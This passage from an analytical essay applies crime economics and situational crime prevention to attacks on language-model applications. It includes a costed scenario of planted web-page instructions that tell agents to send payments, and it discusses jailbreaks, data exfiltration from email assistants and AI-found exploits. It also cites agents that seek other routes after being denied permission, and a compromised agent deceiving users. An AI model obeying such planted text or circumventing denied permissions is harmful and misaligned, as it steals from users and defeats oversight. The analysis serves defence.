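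The simple counts support the model fairly well. In every category of software, the second attack most often used the same vulnerability as the first. Even among attacks 1,000 days apart, about 20 per cent used the same exploit. Server software fitted the model less well, because attackers sometimes used two exploits against the same version more often than they used exploits against different versions, but the difference was small enough to be chance. Internet Explorer clearly broke the expected order. Allodi and colleagues traced this to a single pair of vulnerabilities whose exploits had essentially the same code with the variables renamed. They count the case as support for the model, because a work-averse attacker would add an exploit that takes no extra work. That is reasonable, although they found the explanation after seeing the result.

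The regressions are weaker evidence. They relate the logarithm of the number of machines attacked to the delay and to the second vulnerability's complexity and impact (how much control it gives the attacker). Some versions add controls for the user's region, travel, software upgrades and usual exposure to attacks. The fullest model gave these coefficients:

| Variable | Predicted sign | Least squares, no controls | Least squares, controls | Robust fit, no controls | Robust fit, controls |
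|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delay between attacks, in years | − | −0.005 | −0.091 | −0.004 | −0.071 |
| Low complexity | − | −0.313 | −0.464 | −0.220 | −0.314 |
| High impact | + | 0.144 | 0.236 | 0.063 | 0.131 |
| Higher impact than the previous vulnerability | − | −0.088 | −0.209 | **0.012** | −0.087 |

Fifteen of the sixteen signs agree with the predictions. The exception is the coefficient in bold, which Allodi and colleagues don't mention. They do mention that in a simpler model containing only the delay, its coefficient is positive (0.018 with least squares and 0.012 with the robust fit) when it should be negative.

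The model also fits poorly. With least squares, the delay alone explains almost none of the variation in the number of machines attacked, and all four variables together explain 1.7 per cent. Adding the controls raises this to 13 per cent, but the delay and the controls explain 9.3 per cent without complexity or impact. Every coefficient is statistically significant, which means little with more than two million rows. Although most coefficients have the expected sign, the model would hardly help predict how many machines a given exploit will hit.

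Allodi and colleagues also concede that the predicted reuse of a few old techniques could have other explanations. Perhaps only a few people can write good exploits, or attackers struggle to find reliable suppliers. If a shortage of skilled writers is the cause, new exploits should spread fast once good ones become easy to make. But an attacker whose old exploit still works might see no reason to switch.

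### What a planted payment instruction might earn

We need numbers to apply the profit condition to a particular attack. Suppose somebody plants text on a web page telling visiting agents to send a payment. The figures below are illustrative, and the two columns differ only in the share of agents that can pay.

| Step | Few agents can pay | More agents can pay |
|---|---|---|
| Visits by agents | 100,000 | 100,000 |
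| Visits in which the agent follows the text (1%) | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Of those, agents able to pay (0.1% or 5%) | 1 | 50 |
| Thefts cashed out (half) | 0.5 on average | 25 |
| Yield at $200 each | $100 | $5,000 |

The injected text is the same in both columns and succeeds equally often against the agents that read it. The yield rises fiftyfold because companies have given more agents access to money. With the other figures fixed, the expected yield is $100,000 multiplied by the share of agents that can make payments. If the page, the receiving account and the laundering together cost $1,000, the attacker breaks even when that share reaches 1 per cent. A forecaster should therefore track how many agents can spend money at least as closely as how often injections succeed.

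All five inputs are assumptions. Researchers have measured how often agents follow instructions planted in web pages, but the 1 per cent here is a round number, not one of their results. A website's operator could count visits by agents, at least those that identify themselves. Payment companies could work out how many agents can pay, and banks and police might know how often thieves manage to keep the money. The $200 is a sum small enough that an owner might not notice it at once.

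Multiplying the inputs also assumes they are independent, which they probably aren't. Companies that let an agent spend money have more reason to protect it, so compliance among agents that can pay may be well below average. The visits might not last either, since one complaint could get the page taken down.

Researchers have measured the cost of producing a working injection. *SecPO* (2026) describes a way to train models to resist injections and reports the results of running an automated attacker against a model before and after this training. Among the attacks that succeeded, the average cost rose from $5.92 to $34.90, and the median from $2.56 to $13.20. The training also cut the attacks' success rate by roughly a factor of ten.

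For someone planting text on a public page, the lower success rate matters far more than the higher price. A tenfold fall in compliance would reduce the $5,000 yield to $500, while the attacker pays the extra $29 only once for all 100,000 visits. The price would matter if every target needed its own injection, because it would then be part of c, the cost of each try. Any attack with an expected gain below about $35 per target would lose money.

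Even $35 is very little compared with the cost of a traditional software exploit. Allodi and colleagues argue that attackers change slowly because of a high fixed cost, which injections may not have. If attackers of language-model products keep reusing old phrases, it is more likely because the phrases still work well enough and few people know how to run an automated search.

### What AI makes cheaper

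One objection to this account is that AI will eliminate the costs of attacking. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) argues that automation and falling marginal costs have historically produced the most disruptive changes in attackers' behaviour. If AI drives C towards zero, Herley's condition rules out very few attacks, and work-averse attackers no longer have work to avoid.

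In *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025) make the most detailed case for this view. They value an attack as the profit per exploit times the number of people affected, minus the cost of finding the vulnerability and developing the exploit. This is Herley's condition before dividing by the number of targets. They argue that attackers have until now had to choose between a deep attack on one rich target and a shallow attack on millions of people. A language model could make an attack both broad and deep by finding flaws in programs too obscure to interest a human attacker and tailoring the crime to each victim.

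To test the search for flaws, Carlini and colleagues had a model read the code of 200 Chrome browser extensions with fewer than 1,000 users each. It reported problems in 54, and the researchers confirmed 19 by hand, three of them serious. Running the model cost $270, or $90 per serious flaw, not counting the hours spent checking the reports. The model also couldn't yet produce working exploits. Companies with millions of users were paying an average bounty of $501 for flaws of this kind, so the researchers thought it highly unlikely that attacking such small extensions would pay.

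To test tailoring, they searched half a million emails from the energy company Enron. A conventional tool cost $1.50 and found about 300 passwords. A language model cost $60 to $100, found over 600 and made far fewer mistakes. They estimated that the model was more profitable if a password was worth more than 40 cents. A stronger model worked out from one employee's messages that he was having an affair, information that a blackmailer could use and that would be hard to find with a keyword search. Running that model on the whole collection would have cost several thousand dollars.

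Carlini and colleagues expected prices to fall, and the limits they found in 2025 didn't last long. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could produce working exploits. Vauda's *Failure got cheap* collects the costs Anthropic reported. The model found a 27-year-old flaw in the OpenBSD operating system over about 1,000 runs, which cost less than $20,000 in total. A working exploit for a known Linux vulnerability took about a day and cost less than $2,000. Vauda argues that attackers will now worry less about which targets are worth the effort and more about how many attempts they can afford.

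The profit from an attack is easiest to calculate for smart contracts, programs on a blockchain that hold cryptocurrency and move it automatically. Someone who exploits one usually gets the money in the same step. Anthropic cites a theft of more than $120 million from the trading application Balancer in November 2025, and built a benchmark that scores AI agents by the value of the funds they steal in simulation. In a related experiment reported by The Decoder, agents examined 2,849 new contracts and found two previously unknown flaws. The exploits were worth $3,694, and GPT-5 produced them for $3,476 in computing charges. Schneier (2025) notes in *AIs Exploiting Smart Contracts* that this makes profitable autonomous exploitation technically feasible. Averaged over all the contracts, as the profit condition requires, the exploits yielded about $1.30 per contract and cost $1.22, leaving about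 eight cents before the attacker paid for staff, failed transactions or laundering.

Other tests in 2026 gave less encouraging results for attackers. *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (2026) tested five agents on 22 contracts that people had attacked in real life. None of the 110 attempts made a profit within six hours, although the best agent had scored 61.1 per cent on curated tasks. In *CyberChainBench* (2026), a model that cost $0.37 per case scored 36.6 per cent at exploiting contracts, while one that cost $14.92 scored only 20.2 per cent, so spending more doesn't reliably improve results. AI companies have since released stronger models, and a profit of eight cents can quickly become several dollars if prices fall or success rates rise. On the evidence so far, AI has brought some of these attacks close to breaking even.

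Defenders can also make cheap attempts less productive. Lohn (2026), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, considers a target with n defences, each of which fails with probability p. If N attackers try independently, the chance that at least one gets past everything is

L = 1 − (1 − pⁿ)^N

With ten defences that each fail 43 per cent of the time, five attempts have about one chance in a thousand of producing a breach. If attackers made a million times as many attempts, 17 more defences would keep the risk at that level. Lohn concludes that small additions to a defence can offset exponential growth in attacks.

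This depends on attackers learning nothing from their attempts. If they find out which defence stopped them and keep every advance they make, Lohn's formula for the average number of attempts becomes n(1 − p)/p. Against 27 defences of the same quality, that is about 36 attempts instead of several billion. The defender then has to detect attackers before they get through. Lohn calculates that 15 defences would hold off 100,000 such attackers with more than 95 per cent probability, provided each defence takes about 20 attempts to break and each attempt carries a 5 per cent chance of detection. The defences also have to fail independently. If a chatbot and a filter are built on the same model, the same text might defeat both, and together they would then give little more protection than one.

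### What AI leaves expensive

One of Carlini and colleagues' own tests shows that AI can make part of a theft very cheap and still leave a step it can't perform. They had a model operate the website of a large international bank, as malicious code might after getting into a customer's session, and wire $500 to an address they chose. The model did this with 11 clicks and seven text entries, for $3. But the bank asks customers to confirm any transfer to a new recipient by a second method, and a thief without access to that method would have got nothing.

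Romance-baiting, a scam that builds an online relationship in order to sell the victim a fake investment, is a more likely candidate for automation. According to *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), most of the labour goes into making contact and building trust, and trafficked or coerced workers do much of it, keeping up dozens of conversations at once. Language models could take over both stages. Scammers could then scale the patient work on each victim, which Herley's model treats as non-scalable. They would still have to collect and hide the money, and there would be more of it.

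Forum evidence also suggests that this last stage is hard. Hughes and colleagues say the boring work of administration, cashing out and managing customers is a key barrier to growth for many criminal businesses, partly because police, defenders and infrastructure providers keep making it harder. Discussion of laundering on Dread is lively, averaging 5.9 comments per post, and Sundriyal and colleagues take this as a sign that cashing out is complicated enough to need a lot of troubleshooting. Only 985 of the 15,025 accounts that posted in the hacking community also posted in the laundering one. A hacker who saves money on writing exploits may end up paying more of the proceeds to whoever can launder them.

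Avoiding arrest is the attacker's least understood cost. The attacker needs accounts, suppliers and buyers, and the police can use any of them to trace the attack. In 2023 the authorities seized Genesis Market, where criminals had traded about 1.5 million stolen digital identities. A language model might help an offender keep a false identity consistent or write a convincing letter to a bank, but using one might also leave detailed records of everything the offender asked for. None of these studies estimates the monetary value of the risk of arrest, so C is always somewhat higher than their figures suggest.

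Cashing out could become cheap too. Carlini and colleagues point to Bitcoin, which changed the economics of malicious software by making illicit payments easier. Agents that hold cryptocurrency could bring a similar change. If a planted instruction can trigger a payment that nobody can reverse, the thief no longer needs a money mule, and more than the assumed half of thefts would bring in money. Giving agents irreversible means of payment may therefore do more to attract thieves than any improvement in the injections.

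### Whether attackers have become less selective

The share of available vulnerabilities that attackers exploit appears to have fallen, though it should have risen by now if AI had removed the cost barrier. *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026), from the security company VulnCheck, counted 495 vulnerabilities with a first confirmed exploitation in the first half of 2026. That was equal to 1.4 per cent of the number published, down from 1.9 per cent a year earlier, because the number published grew much faster than the number exploited. VulnCheck also reports that attackers had exploited 14 (1.3 per cent) of 1,061 vulnerabilities that people had found with the help of AI.

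Attackers seem to be selective even when exploit code is available. VulnCheck tracked more than 14,000 exploits for over 10,000 vulnerabilities published in 2025, and attackers had used about 1 per cent of that year's vulnerabilities by the end of December. Some of the exploit code was written by AI, and much of that didn't work, so there were fewer working exploits than the total. Still, the figures fit an attacker who picks a few profitable vulnerabilities much better than one who tries everything.

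However, the median time from a vulnerability's publication to known exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days, according to VulnCheck. Rapid7's *2026 Global Threat Landscape Report* (2026) found that confirmed exploitation of newly published, high-severity vulnerabilities more than doubled in 2025, from 71 to 146. Rapid7 sells protection against such attacks, but its count goes against the prediction that attackers will be slow to adopt new exploits. Attackers seem to remain selective but to exploit the flaws they choose sooner. This could happen if exploits became cheaper to build but other costs still made most flaws not worth exploiting.

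However, these counts would not include much of the change that Carlini and colleagues expect, because they cover only published vulnerabilities and confirmed attacks. If an extension has a few hundred users, there may be nobody to publish its vulnerabilities or confirm attacks on it. When the researchers reported the flaws they had found to the extensions' developers, only one developer replied.

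## What makes an application an easy target

If attackers exploit only a few of the flaws open to them, some targets must be more inviting than others. The best-known explanation is routine activity theory, which Lawrence Cohen and Marcus Felson published in 1979 to explain how US crime rates had changed since 1947. In its original form, a predatory crime happens when a likely offender and a suitable target are in the same place at the same time, with no capable guardian to protect the target. *Situational measures and mechanisms*, a textbook chapter on crime prevention, illustrates the theory with two postwar changes. Factories produced valuable goods that a thief could carry away, and fewer homes had somebody in them to keep watch as more women took paid jobs, so crime could rise even if people were no more inclined to steal.

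The chapter also revises the theory's account of guardians. They have to be credible more than capable, since dummy cameras have sometimes kept thieves away. The chapter adds the condition that the offender must have the tools and skills to commit the crime.

### Offender, target and guardian

For a language-model application, a likely offender is anyone with a motive who can get text in front of the model. Most people have enough skill, because they can write the attack in ordinary language. The target is whatever the attacker wants to take or use, such as a forbidden answer, free computing time, a mailbox or a payment. The guardians are the provider's staff and monitoring systems, the person using the product, the employer's security team and the bank. A model's refusals work more like a lock. They make the attack harder, but nobody learns of it unless the provider keeps a record.

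Cohen and Felson judged how suitable a target is by its value, inertia, visibility and accessibility. Inertia originally meant things like weight, so burglars prefer jewellery to refrigerators. Data has almost no inertia, because a thief can copy it in seconds. Money also has very little unless the bank can reverse the payment, in which case it has a good deal.

### Crime without a shared place or time

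Researchers have disputed for two decades whether any of this works online. Yar (2005) asked whether a theory that depends on people and things meeting in space and time could apply to virtual settings. *Environmental Criminology and cybercrime* (Miró-Llinares and Moneva, 2020) summarises his objections that virtual places come and go, that there is no distance between them, and that online events lack the regular order in time that lets a criminologist predict when offender and target will meet.

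Defenders of the theory reply that attacker and target still meet, but needn't be present at the same time. Miró-Llinares and Moneva point out that a phishing victim still has to open the email. They propose treating a forum, an inbox or a social network as a "cyber place", with its own visitors, rules and degree of supervision. Indirect prompt injection fits this reply well, since someone can plant text on a page in March and an agent can read it there in June. Some daily patterns also persist online. Ife and colleagues cite studies in which networks of infected computers were busiest during the day, when people had their machines switched on.

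Burglars tend to offend near places they know, which helps police predict where they will strike. An attacker can reach a chatbot in another country as easily as one at home, so a forecaster needs a substitute for distance. This might be whether the attacker has heard of a product, has an account on it or can find it with a search engine. Ife and colleagues give an example in which familiarity seems to have mattered more than weakness. Attackers targeted Windows, which had about 80 per cent of the market, more than its rivals, even though it had fewer vulnerabilities.

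*Applying routine activity theory to cybercrime* (Leukfeldt and Yar, 2016) used a sample of 9,161 people to test which of the theory's elements were associated with being a victim of six cybercrimes. Visibility clearly mattered. Accessibility and people's own precautions gave mixed results, while value and technical protection, such as security software, had almost no effect. Other studies disagree with one another, which *A Systematic Literature Review of Routine Activity Theory's Applicability in Cybercrimes* attributes partly to differences between the crimes.

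The result for value is evidence against part of the opportunity prediction, which says that attackers make more attempts where they have more to gain. One possible reason is that an attacker using what Herley calls a scalable attack doesn't need to pick out rich victims. Value may still predict which products are attacked better than it predicts which users of the same product are attacked. For mass attacks, though, a forecaster should probably give more weight to how many people can find an application than to the value of what it holds.

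### What happens to an unguarded server

In *OllamaDrama*, Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis (2026) measured the traffic reaching publicly accessible language-model servers. They built decoys that imitated Ollama, a program for running models on one's own computer that requires no password by default. Four of these decoys ran from 29 June to 20 September 2026, two in a commercial cloud and two on a university network, and recorded 290,887 interactions from 2,793 internet addresses.

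In about 79 per cent of the interactions, visitors only requested information such as the software version or the available models. Most of the prompts were trivial, such as a multiplication or a request to repeat a word, and probably served to check whether a model would answer. Far fewer visitors tried to run software that mines cryptocurrency, read stored credentials, or download models altered so they wouldn't refuse requests. Of about 56,000 interactions that would have run a model, only 19 contained what the researchers classed as toxic prompts, such as requests for drug recipes.

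This fits the motive prediction, but the decoys had no model behind them. Someone who wanted forbidden text would have noticed this after one or two questions and left, so the 19 prompts may greatly understate the demand for such text. Some of the probing also came from legitimate research scanners.

Two of the study's decoys gave fixed replies, while the other two could do simple sums and keep track of a visitor's earlier requests. Almost the same number of addresses visited each kind (1,799 and 1,859), and the more convincing decoys had a somewhat higher rate of return visits, 69 per cent against 63. Visitors evidently came because they could reach the server, before they knew what it offered. None of the decoys had a visible guardian or anything much worth stealing, so the study can't show how either would have changed the number of attempts.

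### Three applications compared

The table describes typical designs for a public chatbot with no tools, an assistant that reads and sends a user's email, and an agent that shops on a user's behalf. A particular product may differ.

| Feature | Public chatbot | Email assistant | Purchasing agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can reach it | Anyone with an account, which is often free | Anyone who can email its user | Anyone whose listing, review or page it reads |
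| What it holds | Its answers and computing time | Private messages, contacts, password-reset links, the power to send | Permission to spend, payment details, a home address |
| Cashing out | Unnecessary if the attacker wants the answer itself | The data must leave the mailbox and then find a use or a buyer | Easy for a seller, harder for a thief if payments are reversible |
| What the attacker sees of a failed try | A refusal, immediately | Usually nothing | At best, a visit without an order |
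| Who is watching | The provider | The email provider, perhaps an employer, sometimes the user | The user, the card issuer, the marketplace |
| Most likely attempts | Jailbreaks for content or amusement | Phishing with added instructions, some spying | Promotion, then fake shops, then direct theft |

The chatbot should draw by far the most attempts per attacker, because a user who is refused loses nothing and learns what to change. Few of these attempts are likely to come from serious criminals. *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* found that models gave very little usable help with such crimes unless the testers used advanced jailbreaks. Testers got more help by splitting a request into innocent-looking questions than by asking openly, so a patient fraudster might get some help from the chatbot without doing anything that looks like an attack.

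An email assistant holds much more than the chatbot, but an attacker who sends it a planted instruction and gets no reply can't tell whether the filter caught the message, the model ignored it or the user never opened the assistant. This lack of feedback protects a company's custom-built assistant better than a mass-market one, since anyone can open an account on a mass-market assistant and practise on their own mailbox. The most likely attackers are people who already send phishing emails and can easily add a paragraph, and a few spies who want one particular person's messages. There should be fewer attempts than on the chatbot, but victims should lose much more when one succeeds.

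Sellers will probably target the purchasing agent before thieves do, because they can profit from promoting their products without laundering money. They can also try several wordings to see which brings in more orders. Setting up a fake shop is the next easiest attack, because the theft looks like a sale. Instructions to send money directly to a stranger will probably remain rarer as long as card issuers can reverse the payment.

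This comparison would be wrong if thieves aimed as much text at products that can't make payments as at products that can. This is hard to check on public web pages, because the chatbot's search tool and the purchasing agent may read the same page, and whoever planted the text couldn't control which one did. Text that names a particular payment tool would be better evidence of what its author intended.

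### Twenty-five ways to change the setting

Situational crime prevention turns this kind of analysis into a checklist. Clarke's early version grouped twelve techniques by whether they increased effort, increased risk or reduced reward. In 1997 he reworded the headings to refer to perceived effort, perceived risk and anticipated reward, since offenders act on what they believe about a target. Cornish and Clarke's 2003 version has 25 techniques and adds headings for provocations and excuses. *Situational measures and mechanisms* gives the full list. The right-hand column below applies it to language-model applications.

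| Heading | Techniques | Example measures |
|---|---|---|
| Increase the effort | Harden targets, control access, screen exits, deflect offenders, control tools and weapons | Fewer permissions, checks on outgoing links |
| Increase the risks | Extend guardianship, assist natural surveillance, reduce anonymity, use place managers, strengthen formal surveillance | Account checks, logging, human approval |
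| Reduce the rewards | Conceal targets, remove targets, identify property, disrupt markets, deny benefits | Spending limits, delayed payments to new payees |
| Reduce provocations | Reduce frustration and stress, avoid disputes, reduce emotional arousal, neutralise peer pressure, discourage imitation | Considerate crawlers, quick fixes for publicised jailbreaks |
| Remove excuses | Set rules, post instructions, alert conscience, assist compliance, control drugs and alcohol | Clear rules for crawlers, notices to job applicants |

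#### Effort

Cutting an agent's permissions can stop an attacker from completing an attack. The injection may still fool the model, but the resulting action fails. *The Agent Clicks Approve* (2026) cites an experiment that replayed actions a model had already chosen, using both broad credentials and credentials limited to the task. Since the model's decisions were the same in both cases, the credentials determined whether the actions went through.

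Permissions that confine an agent to a workspace can still be too broad. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described agents that stayed within the allowed workspace but did more there than the practitioners had expected. Agents also look for another way to finish a task after being denied permission, so blocking one route may not help if another is overlooked.

A designer can also make it harder to get data out. Hartel and Junger (2019) note in *Computer science* that, online, screening exits matters as much as keeping intruders out. *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) describes defences of this kind in Google's email assistant, including cleaning up web addresses, which an attacker could use to carry data away, and rules about which tools the assistant may use together. An attacker who knows about these defences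 has to plan how to steal the data as well as how to deceive the model, and may decide that ordinary phishing is easier.

#### Risk

Account checks and logs affect whether an attacker expects to get caught. POP Center, a US resource on problem-oriented policing, reports that offenders in interviews worry more about being caught than about the punishment. A verified account could attach a jailbreaker's name to what would otherwise be an anonymous game. Hartel and Junger add that a log can deter people who know about it, though it doesn't stop a crime by itself.

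Publicizing a safeguard can help deter attacks. In a study of three villages in South Wales, Gloria Laycock found that burglary fell after a heavily advertised property-marking scheme, although the marks had not increased the real risk to burglars. She attributed the fall to the publicity. A provider that logs everything and mentions it only in its privacy policy probably collects good evidence but deters few attackers.

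These measures do less against indirect prompt injection, because the person who planted the text never logs in to the product and the log shows the victim's account. Hartel and Junger describe the same problem with hackers, who prefer to work from hijacked computers, so tracing an attack leads to someone else's machine. The attacker is most exposed at the account that receives the money, where a bank's identity checks may do more than anything the agent's developer can add.

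Requiring human approval puts a guardian at the moment of the main action. It does little to increase an anonymous attacker's risk of arrest, but it can make a successful theft much less likely if the person pays attention, which can't be assumed. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) studied 290 reports on coding agents and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105. In 80, the user had approved actions automatically, often to avoid answering hundreds of approval prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt didn't give the user enough information to judge the action. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) adds that a harmless-looking action may complete a harmful sequence that the prompt doesn't show. It also cites a study in which people rarely noticed that a compromised agent was deceiving them.

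Asking for approval more often may make this worse. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models reviewers who get tired and start to approve everything, and finds that the safest policy sends them only some of the agent's actions. This is a simulation rather than a study of real reviewers, but it agrees with *Let the Agent Do It?*, which suggests that repeated approval may reflect habit or fatigue more than trust. It would make sense for the purchasing agent to ask about a new payee or an unusually large sum, but not about the weekly groceries. An attacker may then stay below the threshold, so approval works better with a spending limit.

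#### Reward

A spending limit lowers the attacker's expected gain, which makes the application a less attractive target. If an agent can spend only $50 a day, a thief who has to pay for a fake shop and a money mule needs many more victims to break even. Delaying payments to new recipients also lowers the expected gain, because the owner has time to cancel, and it doesn't limit normal purchases.

A limit on how much an attacker can take prevents attempts only if attackers know about it. A secret cap of $50 reduces the victim's loss as much as a published one, but thieves will still try. If a company published the exact figure, though, attackers would know how much they could take without triggering an alarm, so it might do better to announce that limits exist without disclosing the amount.

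Some measures fit under more than one heading. Encrypting a laptop makes the data harder to get and the stolen laptop less valuable, and Hartel and Junger found that earlier reviews had classified it both ways. Removing old emails from the assistant's reach has a similar effect, since it leaves the attacker less to find and less to sell.

#### Provocations and excuses

The measures under the last two headings affect whether somebody starts at all, and they apply mostly to people who wouldn't otherwise attack anything. Crawler operators could give website owners less reason to plant hostile text by limiting how often they visit and by leaving when asked. Providers could also fix a publicised jailbreak quickly, so that it no longer works by the time people who read about it try it. Hartel and Junger list quick software patching as a way to discourage imitation, since hackers often use one another's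 exploits.

Clear rules for crawlers would make it harder for both crawler operators and site owners to excuse what they do. Site owners could publish what agents may read and do on their sites, and industry rules could define which countermeasures are acceptable. For example, a site might be allowed to tell an agent to leave but not to ask it for its user's data. Such rules, like a warning to job applicants about hidden text, affect whether people see the act as acceptable.

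### How well such measures work offline

Most of the evidence comes from streets, car parks and houses. In a review that New Zealand Ministry of Justice's *Situational Crime Prevention* (2017) describes, 154 of 206 evaluations, or 75 per cent, concluded that the measure had worked. That figure counts verdicts rather than measuring effects, and researchers may be less likely to publish failures. The ministry also collected reviews of particular measures:

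| Measure | Studies reviewed | Reduction on the ministry's scale |
|---|---|---|
| Lockable gates on alleys | 6 | 13% |
| Better street lighting | 13 | 6% |
| Security cameras | 41 | 4% |
| Target hardening for previous burglary victims | 27 | 4% |

The scale the ministry uses to compare measures assumes that half of untreated offenders would reoffend, and it makes the effects look smaller than they were. For example, the 4 per cent for target hardening corresponds to a 15.5 per cent fall in burglary compared with control groups. Results also depend on the setting. Cameras cut vehicle crime in car parks by about half, but have not been shown to reduce assaults in public. The ministry rates the whole approach as promising, but only for property crime and public disorder.

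Steering locks show why the choice of outcome matters. Britain required them on new cars from 1971, and in London the number of new cars taken fell from 192 in 1969 to 47 in 1973. The total barely changed, from 917 to 918, because thieves took more old cars. Counting only new cars would have overestimated the benefit to the city. Data from only two years, with no comparison city, can't show what would have happened without the locks.

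The evidence for guardianship is striking but weaker. In a study of Manchester buses, the back seats on the upper deck of buses with only a driver had more than twenty times as much damage as the front seats of buses that also had a conductor. The researchers didn't assign conductors at random, but they found that differences in the passengers couldn't account for a gap that large.

### How well they work online

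The evidence is much thinner for online crime. Ho, Ko and Mazerolle, in *Situational Crime Prevention (SCP) techniques to prevent and control cybercrimes*, reviewed 352 articles and noted that most research applying the approach to cybercrime used only a few of the 25 techniques. For *What Works in Situational Cybercrime Prevention?* (2021), the Dutch crime research institute NSCR looked for studies that measured cybercrime before and after an intervention and had a comparable control group. Only experiments with warning banners qualified.

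In most of these experiments, researchers set up decoy computers, waited for hackers to break in and randomly showed them a warning banner, a neutral banner or nothing. Some banners reduced the number of break-ins or the commands that intruders typed, and others had no effect. Intruders who saw a warning left significantly sooner. In one experiment, warnings halved the number of visits to a site that appeared to offer barely legal pornography. When researchers used banners to divert young people from denial-of-service attacks, which overload a website with traffic, the number of attacks stopped rising. Banners therefore seem to work better on curious visitors than on people who have already broken in, roughly as the distinction between mundane offenders and predators would suggest.

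Fraud is closer to what the email assistant and the purchasing agent face. Prenzler (2020) reviewed 19 counter-fraud projects and saw most promise in setting rules, reducing anonymity, adding guardians and surveillance, and making compliance easier. Most projects compared the same group before and after the measure, often over a year or less, so their results don't separate the measure's effect from that of other changes.

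### Measured effects on language-model applications

Researchers have collected very little data on how these measures affect real attempts to attack language-model applications. Google tests its defences by simulating attacks on products such as Gmail with each defence switched on and off. This is a sound way to learn whether an attack would succeed, but it can't show whether a defence would lead real attackers to decide that the effort isn't worthwhile. Gavish gives no figures for attempts by real attackers.

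The best-documented change in 2026 was in the sexualised pictures X users made with Grok, which spread after Elon Musk posted some of his own. The New York Times (2026) counted more than 4.4 million images from Grok between 31 December and 8 January, a fourteenfold increase from 311,762 in the nine days before his posts. Millions of people learned from Musk's posts that the tool was available and easy to use, so the increase supports the opportunity prediction. It also shows why discouraging imitation belongs on the list.

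On 8 January, X restricted image generation to paying subscribers. The Times reports that the number of images dropped significantly. The restriction changed several parts of a user's decision at once. Images now cost money, and, as TechSpot (2026) pointed out, X had the name and card details of anyone who made one. The content also changed. AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) found that about half of 20,000 sampled images from late December and 1 January showed people in minimal clothing. By 13 and 14 January, the share was below 10 per cent.

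A paywall could explain the drop in images, but what the images showed also changed, which suggests that X had added filters too, as AI Forensics inferred. Governments were threatening action in the same week, and on 14 January X announced further restrictions, which Kapoor (2026), in *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok*, describes as a response to the global backlash. No comparable group of users kept the old version on X, so nobody can say how much each change contributed. Grok's separate app remained free, according to Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026), so a count of images on X may miss those made by people who switched to the app.

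Both counts also record images that Grok produced. If a filter blocks nine requests in ten and users keep asking at the same rate, the number of images falls while the number of attempts stays the same. X has not published its records of refused requests, which could settle whether attempts fell.

A better test would combine the warning-banner experiments with decoys like those of Elzer and colleagues. Researchers could put up a few hundred identical decoy assistants, then randomly require an account on some, show a logging notice on others and vary how much money each appears to control. This would show how each feature changes the number of people who attempt an attack, which laboratory tests of injections and counts of successful attacks don't measure.

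## What attackers do when a route is closed

If attempts on a product fall after its provider adds a safeguard, the attackers may have given up, or they may have moved to other targets, which criminologists call displacement. The opposite of displacement is diffusion of benefits, where crime also falls at targets nobody protected. This can happen because offenders overestimate how far a measure reaches or decide that the crime is no longer worth the trouble. For example, a user who gets a warning from one chatbot might suspect that other chatbots keep records too, and stop trying to misuse any of them.

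Guerette and Bowers (2009), in *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, looked for both outcomes in 102 evaluations of situational crime prevention. They distinguished five forms by what the offender changes. Many evaluations checked for more than one form, so there were 572 checks in total. The counts below come from *The Evidence on Displacement*, by the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing (the POP Center), and the examples apply each form to language models.

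| What changes | Example | Checks | Found displacement | Found diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Place | Trying the same jailbreak on another company's chatbot | 272 | 62 (23%) | 100 (37%) |
| Type of offence | Giving up on stealing model access and stealing card numbers | 140 | 36 (26%) | 22 (16%) |
| Target | Planting text for a less protected shopping agent | 80 | 26 (33%) | 19 (24%) |
| Tactic | Rewording a prompt, or downloading a model instead | 49 | 11 (22%) | 6 (12%) |
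| Time | Attacking at night, when fewer staff are on duty | 31 | 11 (35%) | 5 (16%) |

The checks found displacement 26 per cent of the time and diffusion 27 per cent, but two-thirds of the diffusion findings concern place. For the other four forms combined, displacement was more common, at 28 per cent compared with 17 per cent for diffusion. Even the figures for place may be too optimistic for language models. Diffusion between neighbouring streets depends partly on burglars not knowing where a measure ends, but a jailbreaker can find out within a minute whether a prompt works on another chatbot.

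The percentages are a rough guide. According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's notes on the data, two reviewers recorded whether the evidence in each evaluation was "consistent with" displacement or diffusion, which doesn't show that particular offenders moved. Evaluators also can't detect displacement into places or crimes they have no data on. In 13 studies with enough data to compare effect sizes, displacement between places was usually smaller than the gain from the measure.

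Later reviews concentrated on policing. *Spatial displacement and diffusion of benefits among geographically focused policing initiatives* (Bowers, Johnson and colleagues, 2011) pooled the results of 16 evaluations and found diffusion at least as likely as displacement. The research organisation 3ie rates confidence in this review as "low" in its evidence map. In 2012, Braga and colleagues found a small but statistically significant diffusion across 13 studies of policing at crime hot spots, though some of the same studies appear in both reviews.

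Whether offenders switch to another target or tactic depends mainly on how motivated they are, which alternatives they know and how close those alternatives are, according to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing. If the local supermarket improves its security, a casual shoplifter probably won't travel to a distant one. Highly motivated offenders will work to learn new skills, but most others stick to targets and tactics like the ones they know. People who attack language models can easily reach familiar alternatives, but their motivation varies as much as shoplifters' does.

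### What happened when police seized attack sellers

Some of the best data on displacement online concern booters, websites that sell denial-of-service attacks to people with little technical skill, starting at a few dollars a month. In December 2018 the police took down 15 of them. Kopp, Santanna and colleagues (2019), in *DDoS Hide & Seek*, measured traffic at a major internet exchange and two internet providers, and found only a temporary fall in attacks. One booter soon reopened at a new web address.

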